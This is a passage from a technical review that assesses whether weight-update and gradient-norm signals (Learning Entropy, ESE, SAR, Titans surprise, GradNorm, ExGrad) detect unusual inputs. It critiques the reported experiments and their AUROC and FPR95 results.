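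Multiplying the factors treats the weight changes as independent, but they cannot be, because every update in these filters contains the same error. One large error can push all 15 weights over their thresholds together. If each weight then has a factor of 0.1, the score is 34.5, the same as for 15 independent one-in-ten events. ESE can still rank observations, but it is not the logarithm of a real probability.

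### The experiments

Vrba and Mareš repeated the Mackey–Glass test with 701 points, raising the value at point 523 by 5%. They used a quadratic unit with 15 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a history of 300 updates. ESE peaked at the altered point. ELBND and the summed z-score version of Learning Entropy both peaked at the largest prediction error, which was at a different point.

This result comes from a single disturbance in a single series, and it doesn't overturn Bukovsky's, which used the multi-$\alpha$ count, a window of 60 and a learning rate of 0.1. Together, the two results show how much detection depends on the settings, since Learning Entropy found a 1% disturbance in one set-up and missed a 5% disturbance in the other.

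Vrba and Mareš then tried four more artificial changes, each in one run. In three of them, the output was initially $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ plus noise, with random inputs. In the trend test, a term that grew steadily with time replaced the product.

- When the noise doubled, ESE peaked at the change and the other two scores responded late.
- When the coefficients changed from (1, 1, 1) to (0.4, 1.6, 0.99), ESE peaked at the change, ELBND was late, and Learning Entropy had its maximum at point 338, well before the change at point 500.
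- When the slope of a trend rose from 0.01 to 0.0105, all three scores peaked at the change.
- When the noise disappeared, only ESE responded, and only after Vrba and Mareš had refitted it to the *smallest* updates. An operator would have to know in advance to watch for those.

Their last test used real data, three channels of a mouse's brain activity (EEG) in which an expert placed the start of an epileptic seizure at about sample 1,700. With a linear filter of ten weights and a history of 1,000 updates, ESE peaked at samples 1,698, 1,727 and 1,735. These peaks are close to the expert's estimate, but the test covered only one seizure, and they chose the filter's structure by experiment. They also did not compare ESE with a simpler measure, such as the signal's amplitude.

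The stronger evidence in *Introduction to Extreme Seeking Entropy* comes from 1,000 runs at each of many noise levels. A run counted as a success if the highest score came no more than ten steps after the change. The table shows some of the success rates. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the output varies ten times as much as the noise, and at 10 decibels, about three times as much.

| Change | Signal-to-noise ratio | ESE | Learning Entropy | ELBND | Plain error |
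|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 41.6 dB | 99.0% | 98.9% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Trend | 20.2 dB | 91.6% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| Trend | 10.0 dB | 76.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Trend | 5.0 dB | 49.0% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 55.6% |
| Coefficients, uniform inputs | 39.7 dB | 100% | 99.5% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Coefficients, uniform inputs | 20.7 dB | 97.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Coefficients, uniform inputs | 10.1 dB | 76.6% | 73.6% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
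| Coefficients, normal inputs | 20.4 dB | 96.1% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Coefficients, normal inputs | 10.1 dB | 71.3% | 69.7% | 70.4% | 65.5% |

For changes in the coefficients, the gain over the plain error is a few percentage points in light noise, but the plain error does better in heavier noise with uniform inputs. The gap is large only in the trend test, which is odd because it combines a sudden jump with a gradual change of direction. The new slope multiplies the time since the start of the run, so the output jumps by about 2 on average when the slope changes at step 200.

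The plain error also did worse in the trend test when there was less noise. In nearly half of the quietest runs, the largest error fell outside the ten steps after the change, presumably because the filter's fit was imperfect elsewhere. ESE and Learning Entropy compare each update with a history of 1,200 earlier ones, while ELBND and the plain error use no history. The two scores with a history found 99% of the changes, and the two without found 68% and 55%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the history rather than from the weight updates. A fairer comparison would use the error divided by its recent standard deviation, which is close to the Kalman innovation test, but Vrba and Mareš did not include it.

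Vrba and Mareš's follow-up, *ROC Analysis of Extreme Seeking Entropy for Trend Change Detection*, ran the trend test 10,000 times at each of six noise levels. It compared the ten-step block containing the change with a randomly chosen block from the same run. In the lightest noise, the AUROC was 99.5% for both ESE and Learning Entropy and 82.3% for ELBND. In the heaviest noise, it was 91.3% for ESE, 90.6% for Learning Entropy and 84.5% for ELBND. ESE takes more computation than Learning Entropy, so Learning Entropy looks like the better choice for this kind of change.

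### Can an inaccurate model detect novelty?

Bukovsky and colleagues say that accuracy "is not a necessary requirement for novelty detection". If they are right, an engineer could monitor a complicated process with a crude filter.

Three demonstrations support them. In the 2013 Mackey–Glass test, the errors around the disturbance were smaller than usual. In *Learning Entropy for Novelty Detection*, Bukovsky, Oswald and colleagues added two brief bumps of 0.05 to a much longer Mackey–Glass series. Learning Entropy marked both, although neither was visible in the plot of the errors. In the third, a linear filter with 80 weights followed an animal's heartbeat signal until ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rapid rhythm, set in. Learning Entropy rose at the onset, but the prediction error did not. Each demonstration is a single example with no count of false alarms.

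Taken literally, the claim cannot be right for these filters. Their update is the error times a factor that depends on the input, so a zero error means a zero update. An update can be unusual while the error looks ordinary only if an input term is unusual, or if the error is large compared with the last few dozen errors but not with the whole series. The worked example is the first case, and there a check on the inputs alone would have distinguished 0.8 from 0.1, without any learning or any target. The second case probably explains the 2013 result. Bukovsky notes that the updates did not look remarkable at first sight either, and they stood out only against the previous 60. The error might also have stood out if it had been compared with its own recent values.

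The updates may still be useful because they combine both kinds of evidence in one number, and a filter that is learning computes them anyway. But neither Bukovsky nor Vrba and Mareš tested them against the two simpler checks, so it remains unclear whether the updates add anything.

A crude filter also needs enough pretraining. Bukovsky trained a quadratic unit with 28 weights on 100 points from a simulated chaotic electronic circuit, then disturbed two later values slightly. After 200 passes through the training data, Learning Entropy was high at many ordinary points as well. After 10,000 passes, the two disturbances stood out, even though the filter was still too simple to reproduce the circuit fully. This suggests that the filter doesn't have to be accurate, but it must have learned about as much as it can.

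### Rare data and broken rules

Learning Entropy also rests on a distinction between rare data and data that break a rule the model has learned. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an observation with probability $p$ carries $-\log p$ of information, so rare values are always informative. Bukovsky and colleagues object that a chaotic series produces new values all the time, and a filter that has learned the rule behind them doesn't need to change its weights. A value well within the normal range can break the rule if it follows the wrong predecessors, as the altered points in the Mackey–Glass series do. The same value can also get different scores at different times, because the filter keeps learning in between.

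The distinction is useful, but it depends on the filter having learned the rule itself rather than an approximation that works only on familiar data. Suppose the true rule is $y = x^2$ and a straight line is fitted to it on inputs between 0 and 1. The best line is $y = x - 1/6$, and its error never exceeds 0.17 in that range. At $x = 3$ it predicts 2.83 instead of 9. This observation obeys the rule, but it produces an error of more than 6 and a large update, so a large update doesn't show whether the data is rare or breaks the rule.

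The artificial tests are less useful for judging whether large updates reveal unusual *inputs*, because the inputs in the trend, noise and coefficient experiments come from the same distribution before and after the change. Only the relation between inputs and output changes, as with the heat pumps in the demand forecasting example. High success rates in these experiments are evidence that large updates reveal a change in that relation. There is much less evidence on unusual observations, and it comes from a handful of disturbed series and a few medical recordings.

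### What the method needs

The history of updates has to be a fair sample of normal behaviour. Bukovsky and colleagues tested a case where it was not, using a chaotic series that changed to white noise at point 400 and back to the chaotic series at point 700. Learning Entropy jumped at point 400, then fell as the large updates caused by the noise became the baseline. When the chaotic series returned, the updates got smaller, so the score did not rise at all. The summed z-scores dropped below zero at that point, so checking for low values as well as high ones could have detected the change. Bukovsky and colleagues say they have not met this problem in real data.

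Dohnal and Bukovský (2020), in *Novelty detection based on learning entropy*, state the underlying assumption precisely: until something changes, the updates form a *weakly stationary* process, meaning that their mean, their variance and their correlations over time stay constant. They suggest monitoring the updates with Hotelling's $T^2$, a standard tool of factory quality control:

$$T^2 = (d - \bar{d})^{\top} S^{-1} (d - \bar{d})$$

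Here $d$ is the list of new updates, $\bar{d}$ is its usual mean and $S$ is the matrix of usual variances and covariances. Unlike ESE, this measure accounts for the weights' tendency to change together. It has the same form as the Fisher-scaled score, and $S$ is as hard to store as $F$.

The filters in these experiments have between 3 and 80 weights. With 300 past updates, ESE has to store 4,500 numbers for 15 weights, and would have to store 300 billion for a network with a billion weights. Learning Entropy could use a running mean and variance for each weight, which would take far less memory. Bukovsky and colleagues leave open how to choose or combine individual weights in a deep network.

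An alarm based on the update also has to wait for the target, or correct answer, so a filter that forecasts a day ahead can only warn a day late. *Constraints on Hebbian and STDP learned weights of a spiking neuron* (Chu and Nguyen, 2020) avoids this delay with a learning rule that uses no targets or gradients. Its model is a single artificial neuron that fires when its accumulated input crosses a threshold. The rule then strengthens the input channels that were active just before the neuron fired. In the simplest version, training settles when each channel's share of the total weight equals the probability that the rule strengthens it, so the gap between the two measures how far the neuron is from being settled.

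Chu and Nguyen fed such a neuron pixels from the middle row of handwritten digit images, first 5s, then 1s, then 0s, and the gap widened sharply at each switch. But each image supplied only one randomly chosen pixel, so the neuron needed many images to register a change. It could therefore detect a shift in the stream but not a single odd image.

### From filters to images

Glaser, Bukovsky and Jirina extended the approach to a network with a hidden layer in *Learning Entropy and Spatial Adaptation Dynamics of Multilayer Perceptrons* (June 2026). The network predicts each pixel's brightness from the pixels around it, and it updates after each pixel as it scans the image row by row. Plotting the size of each update at its pixel's position shows where the network changed most. They tested the method on seven simple drawings and four more realistic images, including a circuit board and some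 gears.

The score is the L1 norm of the update. Unlike the score in the earlier papers, it uses no window or count, and it lacks the comparison with each weight's past that made the worked example work.

The maps were brightest at edges, corners and intersections, and they partly matched the output of standard edge and corner detectors. Glaser and colleagues also added up how far the weights moved during each training run and averaged the totals over 100 runs per image. A smooth shading from dark to light had a Shannon entropy of 7.0, because it contains many different greys, but a total movement of only 1.25. A plain circle had an entropy of 1.0 and a total movement of 2.43. This fits the distinction between rare data and broken rules, because each grey in the shading is uncommon but easy to predict from its neighbours.

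None of this tests anomaly detection. The images contain no labelled anomalies, and Glaser and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a false-alarm rate. They also don't compare the map with a plain map of the prediction errors, which might look much the same. Ordinary images contain edges, so if large updates gather there, a monitor that flagged them would raise alarms on almost every image. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) monitors the weights of deeper image classifiers, but to detect altered training settings, such as frozen layers, rather than unusual inputs.

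## Deep networks that update while in use

Some larger networks also keep learning after release, and their learning rules include conflicting assumptions about what a large gradient means. An image classifier may treat an input with a large gradient as noise and skip the update, while a language model with a memory that keeps learning may store the input as important.

### Classifiers that adapt without labels

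A classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes in snow, fog or camera noise. *Test-time adaptation* updates it on the images it receives in use, without labels. One widely used method, Tent, takes the *entropy* of the classifier's output as the loss:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$ for $C$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. Lowering entropy makes the classifier more confident in the class it already favours. Tent changes only a few parameters, which rescale and shift the numbers passing between layers.

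Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that updating a network while it is in use can fail badly. They ran Tent on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using photographs with heavy artificial noise. After a while the classifier put every image in the same class, which is an easy way to reach the low entropy that Tent aims for. As this collapse began, the gradient norm suddenly rose, then fell almost to zero. With milder noise, the classifier worked well and the norm stayed in a stable range. They concluded that certain noisy images with large gradients cause the collapse, although the timing alone can't establish that.

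Two possible remedies are to skip images with large gradients and to *clip* the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set size. Niu and colleagues argue that neither is practical because the scale of gradient norms varies with the model and the kind of corruption. They tried clipping on a second classifier, a vision transformer. Limiting the norm to 1.0 did not prevent collapse. Limiting it to 0.1 did, but the classifier then performed barely better than with no adaptation. An alarm threshold on update size would be hard to set for the same reason.

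Their own method, SAR, filters images by entropy instead, because the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes:

$$\min_\theta \; S(x) \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} H(x; \theta + \epsilon), \qquad S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H(x;\theta) < H_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

1. Leave an image out of the update if its entropy is at or above $H_0 = 0.4 \ln C$. With 1,000 classes, that is 2.76 out of a possible 6.91.
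2. For the remaining images, find the small parameter change $\epsilon$, of length at most $\rho = 0.05$, that would raise the entropy most. Compute the gradient at that point instead of at the current parameters. This steers the classifier towards flat regions of the loss, where a large update does less harm.
3. Keep a moving average of the entropy. If it falls very low, the classifier has probably collapsed, so restore the original parameters.

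The table shows the average accuracy over 15 kinds of severe corruption, with the images arriving one class at a time.

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy minimisation alone | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and flat regions | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With all three steps | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The filter helped both classifiers, which is some evidence that the excluded images were doing damage. But adaptation could still reduce accuracy. On snowy images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 40.4% without adaptation to 23.9% with SAR.

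Entropy is only a rough substitute for the gradient norm. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the score $z_k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$. With two classes, its size is 0.05 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%, and it peaks at 0.22 when they are about 83% and 17%. It is zero at 50% each, where the loss is highest. Assumption 3, that a higher loss gives a larger gradient, therefore fails for the most uncertain outputs. Niu and colleagues plotted entropy against gradient norm and found uncertain images with small gradients and confident images with large ones. They added the second step because the filter lets these confident images through.

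These experiments provide little evidence about detecting unusual inputs, because every image in the stream was corrupted and so unlike the training data. Large gradients marked the images that were dangerous to learn from, but Niu and colleagues did not test whether they also distinguish corrupted images from clean ones. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR by also regularising the classifier's features. It keeps the entropy filter and still describes filtering directly by gradient norm as infeasible.

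### Memory that learns from surprise

Most language models use *attention*, which compares each token with the earlier ones in the text. The cost grows with the square of the text's length. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited span with a memory for everything older. The memory is a small network whose weights change as the model reads. The model converts each token $x_t$ into two lists of numbers, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory $M$ learns to produce the value when given the key:

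$$\ell(M; x_t) = \|M(k_t) - v_t\|_2^2$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss *surprise*, and reason that a larger gradient means an input that differs more from past data. (They describe it in words as the gradient with respect to the input, but their equations use the gradient with respect to the memory's weights.) The full update has two parts:

$$S_t = -\theta_t\, g_t + \eta_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = S_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1}$$

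Here $g_t$ is the gradient for the current token, $\theta_t$ is a learning rate, $\eta_t$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over (the momentum), and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old memory to erase. The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the current token. It uses momentum because important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself.

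Suppose the memory is a single weight of 1, the key is always 1, $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$, and there is no forgetting. A token with the value 6 arrives. The gradient is $2 \times (1 - 6) = -10$, so the weight rises by 1, to 2. The next token has the value 2, which the memory now predicts perfectly. Its gradient is zero, but momentum still raises the weight by 0.5. A monitor that recorded only changes in the memory would therefore show a fairly large update for an unsurprising token. Forgetting causes a similar problem, since it changes the weights even when the gradient and the momentum are zero. A monitor for this kind of model would have to record the gradient itself.

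To process many tokens in parallel, Titans divides the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk using the memory from the start of that chunk. If an unusual name occurs twice in one chunk, the memory used for the second occurrence doesn't yet reflect the first, so the name still counts as equally surprising.

Momentum and forgetting both improved the memory. Without momentum, accuracy on a test of recall from long texts fell from 92.7% to 87.1%, and without forgetting it fell to 85.6%. These experiments measured prediction and recall. They show that the update rule works for deciding what to store, but not that surprise reliably detects unusual inputs, because they included no passages labelled as unusual. Google's announcement, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. It describes a high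 gradient as a sign that the input is "important or anomalous", a distinction that matters for monitoring but hardly matters for storage.

It is also unclear whether the gradient in Titans provides any information beyond the error itself. Titans scales every key to length 1, so if the memory is a single matrix, the gradient norm is exactly twice the size of the error, and both rank tokens identically. The rankings can differ in the deeper memories that Behrouz and colleagues prefer, so it would be useful to test the gradient against the error, but they did not do this.

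*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026), which tests a related design, retracts an earlier claim that storing surprising tokens in a separate cache greatly improves recall. A programming error had let the models copy answers already present in their input. In the corrected version, the model stored tokens whose memory loss exceeded roughly the 95th percentile of recent values, and Swamynathan checked whether the cache contained a number hidden in a long text. In the longer texts, the cache held 49–66% of the number's tokens when the number was halfway through, but at most 1% when it was a tenth of the way through. Early in a text the memory has learned nothing, so every token has a high loss and the number doesn't stand out. The uncertain Kalman filter had the same problem, since a large update from it is only weak evidence that an input is unusual.

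The models had only 15.8 million parameters, and Swamynathan infers that Titans has the same bias without measuring it. The inference is reasonable because Titans' gradient can closely follow its loss. If it is right, a monitor whose memory is reset before each document would be least reliable in the opening passages.

Independent tests of Titans have had mixed results. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model because Google had not released its code. The memory improved film recommendations and slightly improved the prediction of masked words. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new text, accuracy barely changed over 50 passes and then slowly got worse. Updates to the memory therefore don't prove that the model has learned anything useful. *On Memory* (2025) tried Titans memories in networks that predict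 the next video frame, where they did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. The paper suggests that keeping the most surprising moments suits this task poorly, because the next frame depends mainly on recent ones.

Later designs change what counts as surprise, or limit its effect. *ATLAS* (2025) measures surprise over a window of text instead of the current token, which may help memory but makes it harder to trace an update to one input. *It's All Connected* (2025) proposes replacing the squared error with the *Huber loss*, which has this derivative for an error $a$:

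$$\mathcal{H}'(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } |a| \le \delta \\ \delta \, \text{sign}(a) & \text{if } |a| > \delta \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, errors of 5 and 50 contribute equally to the gradient. This cap is meant to stop extreme inputs, such as a typo in a long document, from distorting the memory. It also removes much of the signal that a monitor of update size would use, because once an error exceeds $\delta$, increasing it further doesn't increase the update.

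*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) tests a memory's surprise signal as a detector. A small predictor tries to recover an image's full features from a partly masked version, and the system stores the image only if the prediction error is high. Mouchon first checked that the error separated new classes from known ones, with an AUROC between 93% and 100%. Titans lacks this kind of check, but Mouchon's score is a prediction error computed from a frozen encoder's features, so the check doesn't test gradients or updates as signals.

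### An outlier or a lasting change

A forecasting network that learns online must either ignore surprising data or learn from it. Suppose a meter records 30% more electricity demand on a cold evening than the network predicted. The network should ignore the reading if the meter is faulty, but learn from it quickly if demand rose because many households installed heat pumps. The inputs, target and current parameters are the same in both cases, so the gradient is too, and no calculation on that single update can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires later readings or outside information, such as a repair log.

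In 2016, Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust Online Time Series Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to solve this by using the recent past. Their forecaster was an LSTM, a network that carries information forward through a series, with three layers and 400 units. It predicted one value at a time and updated after each. They called a value suspicious if its error fell in the lowest or highest 5% of the distribution expected from recent errors, so about one ordinary value in ten would also qualify. For suspicious values they multiplied the gradient by a weight:

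$$\beta_t = 0.8\,D_t + 0.2\,s_t, \qquad D_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_t < 5 \\ e^{-d_t} & \text{if } d_t \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of suspicious values among the previous 20, and $d_t$ compares the jumps around suspicious values with the jumps between normal ones. Outliers tend to be rare and to jump sharply. After a lasting change, suspicious values are common at first, but they soon vary about as smoothly as normal data.

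For an isolated spike with $d_t = 10$ and no earlier suspicious values, the weight is about 0.00004, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Some time after a lasting change, half of the last 20 values might be suspicious while $d_t$ has fallen below 5. The weight is then 0.9, and the model learns at nearly full speed. The first value after a large, lasting jump also has a high $d_t$ and no suspicious values before it, so it gets the same tiny weight as an outlier. The method needs later values to distinguish the two. Guo and colleagues accept this because those values will soon raise the weight if the change lasts.

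They compared the method with ordinary updating and with skipping every suspicious value. The table gives the root mean square forecasting error on all values except the outliers.

| Learning rule | Artificial series | Yahoo, artificial | Yahoo, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on everything | 11.01 | 562.56 | 10,104.24 |
| Skip suspicious values | 10.03 | 669.63 | 13,816.99 |
| Weight the gradient | 9.62 | 502.79 | 8,928.92 |

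Weighting the gradients reduced the error by 11–13% compared with ordinary updating. Skipping updates on suspicious values increased the error on both Yahoo datasets, by 19% and 37%, probably because it discarded the first evidence of real changes. The results don't test gradient size as a detector, since Guo and colleagues identified suspicious values from the forecasting error and only then changed the gradient.

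The designs draw different conclusions from similar evidence:

| Design | What a large gradient or error suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | A noisy image that could damage the model | Leave out high-entropy images and limit the harm from the rest |
| Titans | Information worth remembering | Change the memory more |
| Memory with Huber loss | Possibly a one-off mistake | Limit the size of the update |
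| Weighted forecasting | An outlier or a lasting change | Shrink the update until similar values follow |

Even a reliable way to tell anomalies from harmless changes would not solve every problem. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that detect anomalies in time series and keep adapting to new data. The usual precaution is to update only on data with a low reconstruction error, but this also excludes normal data that has changed. They compared this precaution with an ideal version that used the benchmark's labels to update on all the normal data and no anomalies.

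Across 180 combinations of dataset, optimiser settings and random seed, adaptation with the usual precaution clearly improved detection over a frozen model in 27, and using the labels to choose the data raised this to 90. In the 63 extra cases, adaptation had apparently failed because the wrong data was chosen. In the other 90, adaptation gave no clear benefit even with the labels, and on one dataset it made detection much worse. The updates reduced the reconstruction error as intended, but that did not reliably make anomalies easier to distinguish from normal data.

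Mao and colleagues scored anomalies by reconstruction error, not by the size of the updates. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests update size as a detector of unusual inputs in a deployed deep network. The nearest work on monitoring is *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025). Its method monitors a classifier that keeps adapting and raises an alarm when the classifier's average error in use has probably risen above an acceptable level. Because true labels are missing, the method estimates errors from the classifier's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability.

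The baseline shifts as the classifier adapts, so Schirmer and colleagues run each new version on the same stored set of labelled examples and choose a new uncertainty threshold. An engineer could recalibrate a gradient threshold in the same way. However, the alarm in their method tracks the model's performance over time, so it would not identify a single strange input.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require a model that learns after release to stay within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation if it moves further away. The initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned, but says that none of these proposals is fully developed. A limit on total distance could catch slow drift through many small updates, which an alarm on individual large updates would miss. For example, a coding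 assistant might gradually refuse fewer dangerous requests.

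## Gradient norms in frozen classifiers

The two best-known gradient detectors for frozen classifiers use different artificial targets. One treats large gradients as a sign of an unfamiliar input, while the other treats them as a sign of a familiar one.

### An artificial label and a second classifier

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed using gradient size to measure how unfamiliar an input is, on the usual reasoning that a trained network needs only small changes for familiar inputs.

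To get a gradient without a true label, they used a label that was absent from the network's training data. Their example is a classifier for dogs and horses that is given the label "car". If the picture shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only has to connect them to the new label. The gradient should be larger for a picture of something unfamiliar, because the network has to learn new features as well. In practice, their label marks every class as correct at once.

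1. Run the image through the network to get a score $z_k$ for each of the $C$ classes.
2. Turn each score into a separate probability, $q_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, and compare it with a target of 1. The loss is $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log q_k$.
3. Compute the gradient, and record its squared L2 norm separately for the weights and biases of each layer.
4. Pass this list of norms to a second, two-layer network, which classifies the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

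In a first experiment, Lee and AlRegib trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on handwritten digits, then computed gradients for handwritten digits, house numbers and three collections of photographs. In many layers the gradients were much smaller for the handwritten digits than for the other images, while the losses overlapped. This is some evidence that gradients contain information that the loss lacks. But the plots show averages for each class, which hide any overlap between individual images, and handwritten digits are easy to tell from photographs.

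In the main tests, the ordinary images were the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 99.8% for house numbers, 99.9% for pictures of scenes, and 93.2% for TinyImageNet, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10. The simplest detector, which flags images whose highest class probability is low, reached 88.3%, 92.8% and 90.1% on the same three sets.

These results are too favourable, because the second network learned from labelled examples of both usual and unusual inputs. Lee and AlRegib used 40% of the gradient records for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing, so the network had already trained on gradients from house numbers before it was tested on detecting them. An operator rarely has examples of the inputs a monitor is meant to detect. The second network can also learn any pattern in the list of norms, including a small gradient in some layer, so its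 success does not establish that unusual inputs have larger gradients.

Huang and colleagues later reran the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, using random noise in place of unusual training images. The average AUROC was 78.3%, and the detector accepted 70.2% of unusual images as ordinary at the FPR95 threshold. ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, which may account for some of the difference. Noise is also a poor substitute for real unusual images, but an operator might have nothing better.

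Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the same method to images altered by an attacker. With ResNet-18, the AUROC was between 90% and 98% for six kinds of attack, while the highest class probability did little better than guessing. Again, the second network trained on examples of the attack it had to detect. They also found that gradient sizes overlapped more when the unusual images resembled the training data, which they took as support for their explanation. However, the energy score, a simpler detector that uses only the class scores, also did worst on TinyImageNet among the three datasets for the CIFAR-10 network, so the pattern doesn't show that gradients measure missing features.

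### Why the direction can go either way

Igoe and colleagues describe Lee and AlRegib's target as a uniform distribution, but an all-ones label with a separate probability for each class gives a different gradient than a uniform target does. At the last layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to score $z_k$ is $-(1-q_k)/C$. The squared norm of that layer's weight gradient is therefore proportional to the squared norm of the features times $\sum_k (1-q_k)^2$.

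This second factor depends on the absolute level of the scores, which ordinary softmax training does not fix directly because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if a three-class network gives a familiar image the scores (3, −1.6, −1.6), the softmax probability of the first class is 98% and the factor is 1.39. An unfamiliar image with the scores (0, −0.5, −1) has a factor of 1.17, so its gradient is smaller if the features are equally large. Lowering all of the unfamiliar image's scores by 2 keeps its softmax probabilities the same but raises its factor to 2.54, which makes its gradient larger than the familiar image's.

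With this label, unusual inputs can therefore produce large gradients, but are not guaranteed to. Gradients in the earlier layers also depend on the values passing through those layers. Lee and AlRegib's finding about digits is compatible with the opposite finding for a uniform target, because the two methods use different losses and different layers.

### GradNorm

Huang and colleagues' GradNorm needs neither a second network nor examples of unusual inputs.

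1. Run the image through the network to get its features $h$ and class probabilities $p$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target, which gives each class a probability of $1/C$.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for the weights of the last layer only.
4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries.
5. Flag the image as unusual if the total is *below* a threshold, normally one that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

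By the last-layer formula, the total is the size of the features times the concentration of the output:

$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \|h\|_1 \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right|$$

With many classes, the second factor changes little when the classifier is uncertain between a few of them. If the classifier divides its probability evenly among $m$ of the $C$ classes, the factor equals $2(1 - m/C)$. For 1,000 classes, this is 1.998 when the classifier is certain of one class, 1.98 when it is undecided between ten, and 1.8 when it is undecided between a hundred. An image that leaves the classifier undecided between ten classes can therefore score higher than one it classifies with certainty if the first image's features are 1% larger.

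Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. The unusual images came from four collections: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. All of the images belonged to classes absent from ImageNet. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Score | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.96% | 79.29% |
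| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| Feature size alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output concentration alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| GradNorm (the product) | 54.70% | 86.31% |

The energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, is high when at least one class score $z_k$ is high. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much those features usually vary.

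GradNorm was clearly the best of these, and the product did much better than either factor alone. But GradNorm still accepted more than half of the unusual images as ordinary. Its advantage was also smaller on a second classifier, DenseNet-121, where its FPR95 was 41.0% against 51.3% for energy, but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 88.1% and 87.3%.

The detector's performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. Using the gradients of all parameters raised the FPR95 from 54.70% to 69.35%, and using only the first block of layers raised it to 73.52%. Layers that compute features therefore made the detector worse, whereas one would expect them to help if unfamiliar inputs were detectable because they require new features. The results may be worse with all parameters partly because a single norm for the whole network mostly reflects the layers with the largest gradients.

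The choice of norm mattered even more. Replacing the L1 norm with L2 raised the FPR95 to 76.83%, about the same as for the highest class probability. Huang and colleagues suggest that L2 gives too much weight to a few large entries. A norm with an exponent of 0.8 reduced the FPR95 on textures from 61.4% to 33.4%, but did worse than L1 on the other three collections.

Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as having no settings to tune. That is true for someone who adopts their version, but they compared layers and norms on the same four datasets they used for their main result. Changing the norm shifted the average FPR95 by 22 percentage points, more than GradNorm's 16-point gain over the energy score. The published figures are therefore likely somewhat better than a new user should expect on other data.

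GradNorm gave worse results on larger models. Among five versions of the classifier, a 101-layer model of standard width had the lowest FPR95, at 55.8%, and a model of the same depth but three times the width had the highest, at 66.2%. Between these two models, the AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more parameters than the task needs makes the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. They tested only GradNorm in this comparison, so other detectors may also have lost accuracy. The result is still a reason to doubt that GradNorm would work well on much larger networks.

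### Do the gradients add anything?

Igoe and colleagues questioned whether gradients were responsible for these results. Lee and AlRegib had reasoned that only a new input should require large changes to a network's features, an idea Igoe and colleagues call the *feature-extraction hypothesis*.

With the product formula, an engineer can calculate the exact GradNorm score without computing a gradient, using only the features and probabilities that the classifier computes whenever it processes an image. The score therefore contains no information beyond what is in those features and probabilities.

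The gradient might still have led researchers to an especially good way of combining them. Igoe and colleagues therefore compared GradNorm with simpler scores, and with *ExGrad*, their probability-weighted average of the gradient norm over all labels. At the last layer, it is also a product:

$$\text{ExGrad}(x) = 2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(1-p_k)$$

A high ExGrad score suggests an unusual input, because the score is zero when the classifier assigns all probability to one class and grows as the probability spreads across classes.

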